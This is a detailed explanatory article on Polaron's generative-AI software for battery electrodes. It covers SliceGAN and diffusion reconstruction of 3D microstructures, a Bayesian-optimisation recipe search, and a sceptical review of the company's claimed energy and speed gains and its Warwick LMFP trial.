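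Some of the progress has come from larger training patches. Sugiura and colleagues doubled the patch width to 128 pixels for a 3D-printed steel with long, thin layers. The generated layers then ran for 233 pixels on average, up from 83. The larger patches required a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the layers still broke off in places where the real ones continued.

Metals can be difficult in other ways. *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026), a survey of AI research on how materials deform, reports that SliceGAN has trouble reproducing specified particle sizes and very fine grains. One group avoided this problem by combining SliceGAN with DREAM.3D, a program that packs grains together to match measured statistics.

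Researchers also use *diffusion models*, the type of model behind many AI image generators. During training, software adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This "diffusion" is unrelated to the movement of ions. Diffusion models are usually more stable to train than GANs because they don't need a second network.

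Lee and Ahmed's model, MicroLad, learns from patches of a single 2D image. It builds a volume by removing noise from slices along each of the three axes in turn, working mostly on compressed data to save time. On a three-phase fuel-cell electrode, its largest error in two-point correlation was 6.1%, compared with 11.0% for SliceGAN and 12.4% for an earlier diffusion method.

That comparison overstates MicroLad's advantage, because the 6.1% comes from a version that adjusts the volume to match the two-point correlation, the same statistic that the test measures. Without the adjustment, the largest error was 10.8%, about the same as SliceGAN's. MicroLad is also slower. It takes 71 seconds to generate a cube 256 voxels wide, while SliceGAN can generate one 500 voxels wide in under three seconds.

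Niu and colleagues' diffusion model, REMind, instead fills in the material between two imaged surfaces, so the ion beam can remove thicker layers and the microscope takes fewer pictures. It starts with more information than SliceGAN, but it still requires cutting through the sample and training on detailed 3D data.

### Different volumes can have the same slices

The main objection, which applies to every method that works from flat images, is that the images may not show whether pores connect in 3D. For example, the large pores in an electrode may meet only through narrow necks. Few slices pass through a neck, and those that do show it as a dot a few pixels wide. If the necks were closed, the slices would look almost the same, but ions could no longer pass between the pores. A generator trained on the micrograph could produce either structure.

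Physicists have studied this problem for the two-point correlation. *Understanding Degeneracy of Two-Point Correlation Functions via Debye Random Media* (2021) explains that materials with the same curve generally differ in other ways. When very many structures fit one curve, the curve contains little information about any of them, according to *Microstructural Degeneracy associated with a Two-Point Correlation Function and its Information Content* (Gommes, Jiao and Torquato, 2012). This affects reconstructions in practice. Many years before SliceGAN, *Microstructure analysis of reconstructed porous media* found that the pores in a sandstone rebuilt by a statistical method were much less connected than those in the real rock.

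SliceGAN's critic compares whole patches, which contain far more information than one curve. That narrows the range of possible volumes but doesn't narrow it to one. In one of the seven tests in 2021, Kench and Cooper used side views of a surface dotted with small particles and left out the view from above. The slices from the side looked fine, but the generator had lined the particles up in long diagonal ridges that the real material didn't have.

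Sadeghkhani and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues got a more worrying result when they used SliceGAN on a dense carbonate, a rock with few pores. The pore fraction matched the original to within about one percentage point. But the formation factor, which measures how strongly the pore structure resists transport, ranged from 775 to 5,894 depending on the direction. A volume generated from one image should give similar values in all three directions.

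REMind's tests against real 3D data show the same gap between statistics and performance. When the model filled in ten missing slices between two real ones, the two-point correlation still looked right, but the simulated fuel-cell current was off by about 20%. With up to six missing slices, the current was within about 3%, even though as many as 19% of the voxels were wrong. A generated volume therefore needs the right connections, but not every detail has to be correct.

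How much this matters for a battery depends on the phase. Lee and Ahmed found that transport through the solid phases stays low until they connect from one side to the other, then rises sharply. Pores usually take up enough of an electrode to be well past this point, which may be why SliceGAN did well on the cathode. The carbon and binder are more at risk because they take up much less space. Transport through the binder was 0.8% of its free value in one version of the cathode scan and 24% in the other.

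Cooper accepts part of the objection. The December 2025 abstract says that generative models can "hallucinate physically implausible features" and names three safeguards:

- **Tortuosity depth-profiles** could expose a layer that is blocked or unusually open.
- **Phase topology constraints** are rules about how the phases connect. A rule might forbid particles that float in a pore without touching anything, for example.
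- **Representativeness tests**, such as ImageRep, check whether the image covers enough material.

According to Cooper, the three safeguards reduce the risk and give structures consistent with trends in X-ray scans. The abstract gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how much they reduce it. They should catch many impossible structures, but a volume with closed necks is a possible structure and could pass all three.

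A better test is to compare the generated volume with evidence from outside the slice. Sadeghkhani and colleagues describe work on porous ceramics that compared generated volumes with measurements made by forcing mercury into the real pores. Those measurements depend on how the pores connect. Similar work on cement predicted permeability in line with experiments. A battery maker could check its generated volumes against one good 3D scan of each product, or against a direct measurement of how fast ions cross the electrode.

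### Which model Polaron sells

Public descriptions of Polaron's product mention generating 3D structures from 2D images but don't name the model used. There is still strong evidence linking the product to SliceGAN. Manchester Prize's *Dr Steve Kench*, a short biography, credits Kench with creating SliceGAN and calls Kench's expertise crucial to Polaron's algorithms. Cooper's abstract lists GAN-based generation of 3D volumes among the techniques behind the tools Polaron is supplying.

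The product has probably changed since 2021, though. Ingenia reports that Polaron trains its model for each customer on small sets of images, which is consistent with SliceGAN. But Squires told Beadle that the company collects its own data on different materials to improve its "base models", whereas the original SliceGAN had no base model and started from scratch with each material. For a battery maker, the most important change would be if the model could reproduce a coat whose binder varies with depth, but the public descriptions don't mention whether Polaron's current model can do that.

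## How does the software search for a better manufacturing recipe?

Polaron's founders describe a loop that searches for better electrode recipes. A model generates the microstructure that a recipe should produce, a simulation predicts how a battery with that microstructure would perform, and a search program uses the predicted performance to choose the next recipe. The software needs these predictions because micrographs show only electrodes that the factory has already made.

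Cooper presented the loop at a seminar, *Machine learning for the characterization and design of battery electrodes* (2023). A later talk, *Machine learning for the characterisation and design of battery electrode* (2025), described a loop with the same main parts.

### The design loop

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | A recipe and some random numbers | A 3D phase map |
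| Measure, with TauFactor 2 | The phase map | Pore fraction, tortuosity factor, surface area |
| Simulate, with PyBaMM | Those measurements, the coat thickness, the properties of the chemicals and a current | The battery's voltage over time, and so the energy it delivers |
| Choose, with Bayesian optimisation | All the recipes so far and their scores | The next recipe |

Each pass tests one recipe on a computer. When the scores stop improving, an engineer can try the best recipe in the factory. In *Machine learning for the characterisation and design of electrode materials*, Cooper, Kench and colleagues (2024) call the approach modular, meaning engineers can replace one part and keep the others. To design an alloy, for example, they could swap the battery simulation for one that predicts strength.

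The first step is the unusual one because it uses a trained generator, while other researchers simulate the physics of mixing, coating, drying and rolling, which takes a lot of computing. *Toward High-Performance Energy and Power Battery Cells with Machine Learning-Based Optimization* (Duquesnoy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulating one slurry and the dried electrode it produces can take about 150 hours on a computing cluster. A trained generator takes seconds, but training it requires images of real electrodes made with different recipes.

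### How the generator uses a recipe

SliceGAN's generator receives only random numbers, so it can only produce more of the material it trained on. A *conditional* generator also receives the manufacturing settings. Each training image comes with the settings that produced it. The critic receives the settings along with each image, so it gives even a realistic image a low score if the two don't match. After training, an engineer can keep the settings fixed and change the random numbers to generate many samples of one recipe, or change the settings to see what another recipe would produce.

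*Mastering processing-microstructure complexity through the prediction of thin film structure zone diagrams* (Banko, Lysogorskiy and colleagues, 2019) tested this on hard coatings made of chromium, aluminium, oxygen and nitrogen. The team had images of 123 samples and gave the generator six conditions for each, including the temperature, the aluminium content and the energy of the ions that hit the surface. They kept 13 images out of the training set.

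The researchers used those 13 to test whether the generator could fill a gap in its training data. At 500°C, the training samples had ion energies either below 10 or above 100 electronvolts, and the researchers requested images at 40. In the real coatings, sharp crystal faces gave way to fine grains as the aluminium content rose, and the generated images followed the same trend. The aluminium-rich ones were almost indistinguishable from the real images, while the crystal faces in the chromium-rich ones were less pronounced. The researchers judged the match by eye, without a numerical measure.

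The generator has no images to correct its output outside the range of the training data. Banko and colleagues expect it to fail for an aluminium-rich coating at 1,000°C, because the material would separate into different phases and no training image shows that. Battery electrodes have similar thresholds, such as the roller pressure at which particles start to crack. A generator trained only on images of gently rolled electrodes would probably draw uncracked particles at any pressure.

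There can also be gaps inside the range. If a factory has tried thick coats and fast drying, but never together, the generator has to infer how they interact without examples. A conditional diffusion model for organic solar cells has the same weakness. *3D Multiphase Heterogeneous Microstructure Generation Using Conditional Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the model can also estimate the manufacturing conditions for a structure, but warns that unrealistic inputs can produce impractical structures.

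Cooper lists "porosity, active-material fraction, and binder behaviour" as the processing parameters that the Imperial generators receive. A factory chooses only the active-material fraction directly, when it mixes the slurry. The other two result from the process. An engineer can reach a target porosity fairly easily by adjusting the rollers, but no single control sets binder behaviour, which depends on mixing and drying together. If the loop recommends a certain distribution of binder, someone still has to work out how to produce it.

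### From microstructure to battery performance

PyBaMM (Python Battery Mathematical Modelling) is a free program that can run several kinds of battery model. *BattMo* (2025), a paper about a rival program, describes it as the most popular open-source option its authors know of. Cooper discusses one of PyBaMM's models, the *Doyle–Fuller–Newman model*. Its equations, set out in PyBaMM's *Doyle-Fuller-Newman Model (DFN)*, track charge and lithium in the solid and the electrolyte, and describe the reactions where the two meet.

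PyBaMM simulates a discharge in short time steps and checks after each one whether the voltage has fallen to a cut-off, according to *Lithium-ion battery degradation* (2021). The energy is the current times the voltage, added up over the discharge. A cell that supplies 5 amps at an average of 3.6 volts for an hour delivers 18 watt-hours.

The model is fast because it leaves out most of the 3D structure. It treats the active particles as spheres and describes the rest with a few numbers, as BattMo's *part 2 battery modeling guide* explains. Two generated electrodes with the same thickness, pore fraction, tortuosity factor and surface area would therefore get the same score, even if one had a clogged layer near the top. Cooper handles electrodes that vary with depth by giving the model a tortuosity factor for each depth.

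Many of the model's other inputs, such as how fast lithium moves inside a particle, don't come from the image. Wang, O'Kane and colleagues (2021), including Cooper, reviewed the ways to measure these values and warned that they are hard to estimate and validate. Engineers can also use *PyBOP* (2024), a companion package to PyBaMM, to fit the values to tests on real cells.

### Choosing the next recipe

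If an engineer can set the share of active material, the coat thickness, the oven temperature and the roller pressure to ten levels each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible recipes. *Bayesian optimisation* tries to find a good one by testing only a small fraction of them.

The search has two parts. The *surrogate model* is a quick statistical stand-in for the full test. It predicts the score of every untested recipe, with a margin of uncertainty. The *acquisition function* combines each predicted score and its uncertainty into one number, and the software tests the recipe with the highest number.

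The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar recipes get similar scores. Say the engineer has tested five very different recipes, and they scored 90, 92, 98, 108 and 112. The average is 100 and the typical spread is about 10. With no other information, the surrogate would predict 100 ± 10 for any recipe. A nearby result changes that. If only one tested recipe is close enough to matter, the formulas are:

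k = exp(−d² / 12.5)

predicted score = 100 + k × (nearby score − 100)

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − k²)

Here d is the distance in levels between the two recipes, and k is their similarity, which falls from 1 towards 0 as d grows. The 12.5 sets how fast k falls. That number is invented for this example, but real software estimates it from the data.

A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best score so far, with any shortfall counted as zero:

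expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

μ is the predicted score and σ is its uncertainty. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The table applies the formula to five untested recipes.

| Untested recipe | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level from the best recipe | 111.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
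| Two levels from the best recipe | 108.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Three levels from the best recipe | 105.8 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| Far from every tested recipe | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| One level from the worst recipe | 90.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

The software chooses the second recipe, although the first has a higher predicted score. The first is so close to the best recipe that it will probably score about the same, while the second's score is less certain and could turn out higher. The fourth is the most uncertain, but it would have to beat the average by 12 points to be useful. If the second recipe scores 116, the software will search further among similar recipes. If it scores 101, the predictions for similar recipes will fall, and more distant ones will look better by comparison.

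The results of real tests also vary by chance. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* that the software may therefore suggest testing the same recipe twice. Results vary in the design loop too, even though it runs on a computer, because each set of random numbers gives a slightly different electrode.

If one pass through the loop took a minute, a computer could test all 10,000 recipes for four settings in a week, so a clever search would save only some computing time. A clever search becomes essential with ten settings, which give ten billion recipes, or when every test means building real cells. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) reports that the method works best with fewer than 20 settings and typically allows a few hundred tests at most. An electrode has far more parameters than that, so engineers first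 have to decide which few to adjust.

### A search through generated cathodes

Gayon-Lombardo, Pino-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) tested part of such a loop at Imperial in *Deep Kernel Bayesian Optimisation for Closed-Loop Electrode Microstructure Design with User-Defined Properties*. They reused the generator from *Pores for thought*, where it was trained on 3D images of a lithium-ion cathode. A *kernel*, like k above, is the surrogate's rule for similarity, and "deep" refers to the neural network they combined with it.

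The generator had trained on 13,824 cubes, but they all came from one scan and neighbouring cubes were only eight voxels apart, so they held less data than 13,824 separate cubes would. There were probably 24 positions along each axis, since 13,824 is 24 × 24 × 24. If the cubes were 64 voxels wide, like the ones the generator produces, the whole region was 248 voxels wide and had room for only 27 cubes that didn't overlap.

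The software searched the generator's 64 random numbers, because this generator isn't conditional and so had no manufacturing settings to search. It started with 50 sets of numbers, generated a cathode from each and measured it with TauFactor. For most targets, it then ran up to 500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation with a simpler acquisition function, which added a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted value. The multiple shrank from 1.96 to zero, so the search explored widely at first and later concentrated on the best predictions.

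The two main targets were the surface area of the active particles and the ease of transport through the pores, ε / τ.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Most surface | Surface and active material rose, transport fell |
| Best transport | Transport and pore fraction rose, tortuosity factor and surface fell |
| Both, with equal weight | Surface rose, transport hardly changed |
| Both, with three quarters of the weight on transport | Transport rose, surface fell |
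| Most surface, with active material held constant | Surface still rose |
| Best transport, with pore fraction held constant | Transport still rose, but more slowly |

With the pore fraction held constant, the search could improve the design only by rearranging the material, not by adding pores. The researchers attribute the gain to straighter pores. In a separate test, 30 rounds were enough to produce a cathode whose pore fraction changed steadily from one side to the other.

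Nobody has made any of these cathodes. The study left battery simulations to future work, so it doesn't show that the new structures would store more energy or charge faster. It also gives no recipe for making them, because the generator's random numbers don't correspond to any controls in a factory.

The search may also have left the range in which the generator is reliable. During training, the random numbers came from a bell curve, and only about three in a thousand fell outside ±3. The search could set each of them anywhere between −5 and 5. Gayon-Lombardo and colleagues describe the results as visually realistic, but a generator trained to make realistic images may keep doing so even when the structures could not be manufactured.

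### The target changes the answer

A battery for a power tool and one for a long-range car need different electrodes. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026), which tests an AI agent on simulated batteries, includes a preset for each kind. Compared with the standard cell, the high-power preset has particles 30% smaller and electrodes 10% to 15% thinner. The high-energy preset has electrodes 10% to 25% thicker and pore fractions two or three percentage points lower.

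Duquesnoy and colleagues simulated 174 cathode recipes, varying the share of active material, the share of solids in the slurry and how far the rollers compress the coat. They then used a battery model to simulate discharging each electrode at a rate meant to empty it in an hour. They ran it in COMSOL, a commercial program, instead of PyBaMM, but the type of model was the same. They trained a surrogate model on the results and used Bayesian optimisation to search it for the best recipe under different targets.

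| Target | Active material | Solids in slurry | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most energy in a one-hour discharge | 96.8% | 50.8% | 12.8% |
| For slow discharge | 96.8% | 60.4% | 16.4% |
| For very slow discharge | 96.8% | 72.6% | 35.3% |

More solids gave a heavier, thicker coat. When the battery discharges slowly, ions have time to reach the bottom of this coat, so the battery can use the extra material. In a one-hour discharge, some of that material goes unused, and a thinner, less compressed coat performs better.

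The first recipe maximises energy per kilogram, the third maximises average power per kilogram, and the second gives the two equal weight. The highest average power belongs to an electrode for very slow discharge because average power is energy divided by time, and a coat that is too thick reaches the cut-off voltage early. An electrode that delivers 200 watt-hours per kilogram in an hour averages 200 watts per kilogram, while one that stops after 40 minutes, having delivered only 150 watt-hours per kilogram, averages 225.

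Duquesnoy and colleagues knew this. They used average power as a shortcut to find heavy coats, and warned readers not to confuse their targets with the usual split between energy and power batteries. But they didn't simulate slow discharge, so the second and third recipes are inferred from the one-hour results. A company that told the software only to maximise average power could end up with an electrode that runs out of charge early.

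All three recipes also use the highest share of active material that the researchers allowed, and the third is almost at the upper limit for solids. A wider search range might well have given different recipes.

### How errors reach the recommendation

Errors in the simulation can mislead the search when they vary with the manufacturing settings. If the generator misses the clogged layer that fast drying leaves, for example, fast-dried electrodes will look better in the simulation than they are, and the loop may recommend drying faster. An error that affects every recipe equally, such as the battery model overstating energy by 5%, doesn't change which recipe ranks first.

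The search makes this worse because it picks the recipes with the highest scores, and a recipe can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 100 recipes are equally good and the simulation's score for each is off by about 3% at random. The highest score will then be about 7.5% too high on average, even though no recipe is better than the others. The effect is smaller when similar recipes share the same error, but any gain predicted after a long search is probably somewhat too large.

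The surrogate's margin of uncertainty describes only how far its prediction may be from the simulation's result, not how far the simulation may be from the real battery. After many rounds, the margin can be very small even for a recipe whose performance the simulation gets wrong.

Generators also tend to produce too little variety. *Establishing process-structure linkages using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) trained one on images of heat-treated samples and found that the real microstructures varied more than the generated ones. In a battery, rare bad spots may determine how long the cell lasts, so a generator that leaves them out would make a recipe look more dependable than it is.

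The best protection is to make some of the recommended electrodes and feed the results, including the failures, back into the software. *AI-Guided Design and Optimization of Graphite-Based Anodes via Iterative Experimental Feedback* (Du, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) used software from Citrine Informatics, an American company, to suggest recipes for the negative electrode. This software learned directly from recipes and test results, without microscope images, starting with data from 96 small cells made from 12 slurries. Of the first five recipes tried, four failed during manufacturing. The original data included no failures, so the model had no examples of recipes that couldn't be made.

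The researchers then added labels for whether each slurry had mixed evenly, coated properly and survived the rollers. They also added combinations they knew to be impossible and set limits on the ingredients. All five recipes in the next round produced cells, and 84.8% of those cells reached the target capacity, up from 28.4% in the original data.

That is a large improvement, but the original data was poor and the researchers had deliberately left it that way. Experts also set the limits and picked which suggestions to try. The study didn't include recipes chosen by experts alone, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

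## What evidence is there that it works?

Polaron's best-known claim is that its software can raise a battery's energy density by more than 10%. That figure most likely comes from simulations. Researchers at the University of Warwick have tested the software's recommendations in real battery cells, but the public account of their trial doesn't include the size of the gain. The company and its supporters have also made several claims about speed, with little or no supporting data.

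### The gain of more than 10%

The 10% figure reached a wide audience in March 2025, when Polaron won the Manchester Prize. According to IEN Europe's *AI for Advanced Materials Design Wins Inaugural £1 Million Manchester Prize* (2025), which carries the prize announcement, Polaron's published papers show that such a gain "is possible". The only paper it cites is *Li-ion battery design through microstructural optimization using generative AI*, which Kench, Squires and colleagues published in the journal Matter in December 2024. It cites the paper for a claim about speed, not for the 10%. But Majid, in *Manchester Prize winner uses AI to improve battery materials*, also traces the 10% to a 2024 paper, probably the same one.

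Cooper cites the Matter article in the abstract of a 2025 talk about the design loop, in which PyBaMM simulates a battery for each generated electrode. Cooper and colleagues described the same method in a 2024 abstract. Those two abstracts, the prize announcement and another abstract by Cooper from December 2025 don't mention anyone building a cell to confirm a result, so the 10% is most likely a prediction of how a better electrode would perform.

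Other accounts of the prize used stronger wording. Challenge Works, which runs the prize with the government, wrote that Polaron "has demonstrated" the gain. The Engineer's *Polaron wins £1m Manchester Prize for transforming advanced materials with generative AI* describes the technology as "achieving" it in a recent study, and Ingenia introduces it with "And it works". Readers would probably assume from these that someone had built the better battery. The government was more careful and left the figure out of its own announcement, *British start-up wins £1 million AI prize for breakthrough slashing materials development*.

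By February 2026, news stories about Polaron's business were citing the gain. Pulse 2.0's *Polaron* attributes it to one application in electrode design, and Mundell to "one project", but Digital Watch's *UK startup Polaron secures $8m to scale AI materials technology* credits "early commercial projects". Polaron may have repeated the result for a customer, but none of these accounts names a customer, a type of battery or a test, so it seems more likely that they all refer to the 2024 research.

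Even as a prediction, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the new design was compared with. Beating a poor recipe by 10% is much easier than beating one that a battery maker has refined for years. The result also depends on how fast the simulated battery was discharged.

It's also unclear whether the 10% applies to the electrode or to the whole cell. Suppose the positive coating takes up 40% of a cell's volume, and a better structure lets it store 10% more energy in the same space. The coating could then store the same energy as before in about 36% of the old cell volume. If nothing else changes, the cell's energy density rises by a little under 4%. Majid writes that the gain was for a cell, but most other accounts just say "batteries". The announcement equates the gain with 20 extra miles of driving, which assumes that the car benefits from the full 10% and had a range of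 about 200 miles before.

Choosing the best of many simulated designs also tends to exaggerate the gain, and the exaggeration grows with the number of designs. If 20,000 designs were equally good and their scores had random errors of about 3%, the highest score would be about 12% too high on average, or less if similar designs shared the same error. This could account for part of a predicted 10% gain.

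None of this makes the figure implausible, and other researchers have predicted larger improvements. For example, *Particle scale design of lithium ion battery cathodes* (2025) reports 20% to 60% more specific capacity, the charge stored per gram, from rolling the electrode less and making its binder more porous. Those changes also make the electrode bulkier, so the gain per litre would be smaller. Simulations can produce gains of this size fairly easily, so another simulated gain is weak evidence that Polaron's method finds better batteries than its rivals' methods do.

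### Fifty years of simulation in a day

The prize announcement also claims that Polaron's models can explore in a day what would take the best physics-based simulations about 50 years. According to IEN Europe, this figure assumes 20,000 designs, each taking 12 to 48 hours to simulate.

| Time per simulation | Time for 20,000, one after another |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 27 years |
| 22 hours | 50 years |
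| 48 hours | 110 years |

The 50 years therefore works out to about 22 hours per simulation, which is within the stated range. To finish in one day, Polaron's software would have to handle one design about every four seconds.

Both speeds are believable. SliceGAN can generate a large volume in a few seconds, though the software also has to measure it and simulate the battery. Manufacturing simulations can take even longer than Polaron assumes. Duquesnoy and colleagues reported about 150 hours for one electrode, and at that rate 20,000 designs would take more than 340 years.

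But a company would run many of the simulations at the same time. If it ran 100 at once, it would finish in six months, and if it ran 1,000 at once, it would finish in 18 days. The simulations would still use 50 years of computer time in total, so Polaron's method would be much cheaper to run.

Researchers also wouldn't need to run all 20,000 simulations. Duquesnoy and colleagues simulated 174 recipes, trained a fast statistical model on the results and searched that model's predictions instead. *Particle scale design* combines detailed simulations with fast models in a similar way. At 22 hours each, 174 simulations would take about 160 days one after another, or 16 days if ten ran at a time. The fast model could then score thousands of recipes almost immediately. Compared with this approach, Polaron's software saves weeks or months rather than decades.

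The single day also doesn't include the time it takes to make electrodes and photograph them to train the generator. A physics simulation doesn't need those images, but it does need measured properties of the ingredients.

When the Faraday Institution gave Kench an innovation award in September 2024, it described Kench's AI as both faster and more accurate than physics-based modelling, but it included no figures. Cooper argues that simulations of mixing, coating, drying and rolling are "hard to validate" as well as expensive. If so, the 50-year simulation may not be a reliable check on the one-day answer, and only tests on real electrodes can show which is more accurate.

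Some versions of the claim also differ on what takes a day. Challenge Works says Polaron cuts the development of new advanced materials "from decades to just a day". But exploring designs on a computer is only one part of developing a material. The manufacturer still has to make and test the chosen design.

### The LMFP trial at Warwick

The best public evidence for the software comes from a trial with WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick. The trial used the software on cathodes (positive electrodes) made with lithium manganese iron phosphate (LMFP). A Faraday Institution case study from September 2025 describes the trial and quotes Gerard Bree, an assistant professor at WMG.

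LMFP can store more energy than lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a cheaper battery material already common in electric cars. It costs less than the nickel, manganese and cobalt oxides (NMC) in many other cars because it contains no cobalt. But ions and electrons move through LMFP poorly, so manufacturers have to shorten their path by using very small particles. These clump together in the slurry, which keeps the carbon and binder from spreading evenly through the electrode.

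The trial went as follows:

1. WMG chose three settings to adjust: the ratio of solids to solvent in the slurry, the mixing time, and the density to which the rollers press the coat.
2. Rebecca Sellers and Daniela Proprentner made 27 electrodes on WMG's pilot production line, using various combinations of those settings.
3. The researchers photographed the electrodes with an electron microscope and sent the images to Polaron.
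4. Polaron segmented the images into LMFP particles, pores, and carbon and binder, and generated 3D structures from them.
5. Polaron recommended the combination of settings that should give the best cell performance.
6. WMG tested the recommendation in coin cells, button-sized batteries that laboratories use for quick tests.

According to the case study, the tests confirmed Polaron's predictions. Bree said the work "saved us a lot of time and money", and Kench said that Polaron could now tell customers it had "helped make real cells perform better".

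WMG made and tested the cells itself, so this trial is more independent than anything else published about the product. It isn't fully independent, though, because everyone involved had a reason to present the result well. The Faraday Institution paid for the research that Polaron grew out of, and one of the trial's three aims, according to the Institution's project list, was to "demonstrate the commercial value" of Polaron's tool.

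The case study's main omission is the size of the gain. It includes a "simplified graph" of the optimised electrode's advantage, but no numbers. It doesn't specify whether the electrode stored more energy, charged faster or lasted longer, or which electrode it was compared with. WMG and Polaron don't appear to have published a fuller report.

The number of coin cells tested is also missing, and cells from the same electrode vary. If the researchers tested three cells of each kind, and results typically varied by 3% between identical cells, a gain of less than about 5% could easily be chance. With 12 cells of each kind, they could detect a gain half that size.

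It is also unclear whether the recommended settings were new. Testing three levels of each setting would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, which matches the number of electrodes, though the case study doesn't confirm that WMG did this. If Polaron picked one of the 27, it only had to rank existing electrodes. Recommending a combination in between would have required it to predict the performance of an electrode that nobody had made, which is much harder and closer to what the company sells.

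### Would ordinary experiments have done as well?

Bree contrasts the trial with an older practice of testing perhaps ten densities and keeping the best. That practice doesn't show how settings affect one another, but engineers already have a standard method that does, called *design of experiments*. They vary several settings together in a planned set of trials, fit a formula to the results, and use it to find the best combination.

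A common formula for three settings has ten numbers to fit: a constant, one for each setting, one for each setting squared, and one for each pair of settings, which describes how the two interact. If WMG had tested cells from all 27 electrodes, it would have had more than enough results to fit this formula without the images.

WMG has used such methods before. In *Optimisation of Industrially Relevant Electrode Formulations for LFP Cathodes*, Apachitei, Hidalgo and colleagues tested 17 electrode mixes for adhesion, electrical resistance and battery performance. In *Efficient Analysis of Interdependencies in Electrode Manufacturing*, Haghi, Keilhofer and colleagues combined designed experiments with machine learning to study how manufacturing settings interact. A fair test of Polaron would compare its recommendation with one from a method like these.

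In its project list, the Faraday Institution criticizes the traditional approach as "often inefficient" because it needs so many prototypes. The trial doesn't establish whether this is right. It used 27 electrodes, compared with 17 mixes in the LFP study, but those electrodes may have required only nine mixes, because a laboratory can press pieces of the same coating to three different densities.

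Polaron's clearest advantage may have been in reducing testing. An ordinary designed experiment would have required WMG to build and test cells from all 27 electrodes. The case study mentions coin cells only as a check on the recommendation, so the images may have replaced most of that work. That would be a real saving, but the case study doesn't give the hours or costs needed to measure it.

LMFP was also a fairly easy material to start with. Bree says that manufacturers have much less experience with it than with LFP or NMC, so there should be more room to improve the process. The Faraday Institution's *Turning the screw on electrode mixing* (May 2026) describes a separate WMG project that changed the mixing machine and raised discharge capacity by at least 20% at a rate that would nominally empty the battery in six minutes. A similar gain from Polaron's settings would be useful to LMFP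 makers, but it wouldn't show that the software can improve an NMC electrode that a factory has been tuning for a decade.

### Time saved for customers

Polaron and its supporters have also made several claims about time, none of them with data.

| Claim | Who made it | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 engineer hours saved for one customer | Squires, to Beadle | Image analysis |
| Thousands of hours cut to minutes | Polaron, as reported by Pulse 2.0 | Image analysis |
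| Hundreds of weeks cut to hundreds of hours | Mundell, in Imperial's news articles | The design cycle |

The claim of 1,000 hours saved is the most believable. That is about six months of work for one engineer, and Squires said the customer had saved it over part of a year. If a person needs an hour to analyse a micrograph by hand, the software would only have to process about 1,000 images to save that much time. The published tools from Cooper's group can label an image in seconds, so this is easily achievable.

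Squires didn't name the customer, though, or explain how the hours were counted. People usually make more measurements when software makes them faster. If the customer used to analyse 200 images a year and now analyses 1,200, counting the time the extra 1,000 would have taken by hand as hours saved would be misleading, because nobody would have done that work. The customer would still benefit from the additional measurements, but they wouldn't give its engineers more time for other work.

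Cutting thousands of hours to minutes is a bolder claim. If an image takes an hour by hand and ten seconds on a laptop, 2,000 hours of manual work would take the laptop about five and a half hours. Several faster computers could do it in minutes, but an expert would still have to label some examples and check the results.

The claim about design cycles has the least support. Mundell used the same sentence about hundreds of weeks and hundreds of hours in March 2025 and again in February 2026, without attributing it to anyone. Squires said in the first article that Polaron was working with its first manufacturing customers, and in the second described the work of a year earlier as pilots and "proof-of-concept". Polaron was less than two years old in March 2025 and couldn't have watched a customer's design cycle of several years from start to finish, so the figure is probably an estimate.

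It is also unclear what the hundreds of hours include. Two hundred hours is just over eight days round the clock, or five working weeks for one person. That might be enough to analyse images and search for a recipe, but it leaves little time to make the electrodes and none for a long ageing test. The Warwick trial was planned to last 12 months, or nearly 9,000 hours, and adjusted only three settings. Much of that time probably went on making electrodes, testing cells and ordinary project work, which better software can't shorten much.

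## Is manufacturability the gap in AI for materials, and is Polaron alone in filling it?

Alix Trébaol of Serena justified the investment in Polaron with an argument about the whole field. In the announcement, which Startup Mag quotes, Trébaol made three claims:

- AI is turning atomistic discovery, the search for new compounds by predicting how atoms arrange themselves, into a commodity.
- The winners will be the companies that can predict "real-world industrial manufacturability", meaning whether factories can make a material in practice.
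- "No one but Polaron knows how to do this today."

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, discovery might become cheap while several companies, or none, learn to predict manufacturability. Florian Obst of Speedinvest, which also invested, was more cautious. He praised Polaron for working on the step from research to production, where new materials often fail, but didn't claim that it was the only company doing so.

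### Atoms, microstructures and components

Atomistic discovery and Polaron's software work at very different sizes.

| Scale | Typical size | Example in a battery | What a model can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Up to about a nanometre | The repeating pattern of lithium, metal and oxygen atoms in a cathode crystal | Whether a compound is stable, and its basic properties |
| Microstructure | About 10 nanometres to 100 micrometres | Particles, binder and pores in the coat | How easily ions and electrons move through the coat |
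| Component | Millimetres to metres | A cell or a battery pack | Energy, charging speed and lifetime |

An active particle 10 micrometres wide contains roughly 60 trillion atoms. Atomistic models don't handle that many one by one, so they describe a crystal by its smallest repeating unit, often 20 atoms or fewer, and assume that the unit repeats forever. That can be enough to estimate how much lithium the crystal holds, but the calculation includes no pores, cracks or binder. Polaron's models have the opposite limitation. They treat the active material as one uniform phase, so they can't predict whether an untried compound would store more lithium.

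"Manufacturability" therefore covers two problems: whether a chemist can make a new compound at all, and whether a factory can make an existing product reliably, at scale and with the desired performance. In Mundell's *AI spinout Polaron shortlisted for £1 million Manchester Prize*, Cooper contrasts Polaron's work on existing products with the many AI companies that promise to find the next cathode material. Polaron's customers know they can make their product and want to find out which settings would improve it. Predicting those settings is useful, but it is a narrower task than Trébaol's phrase suggests.

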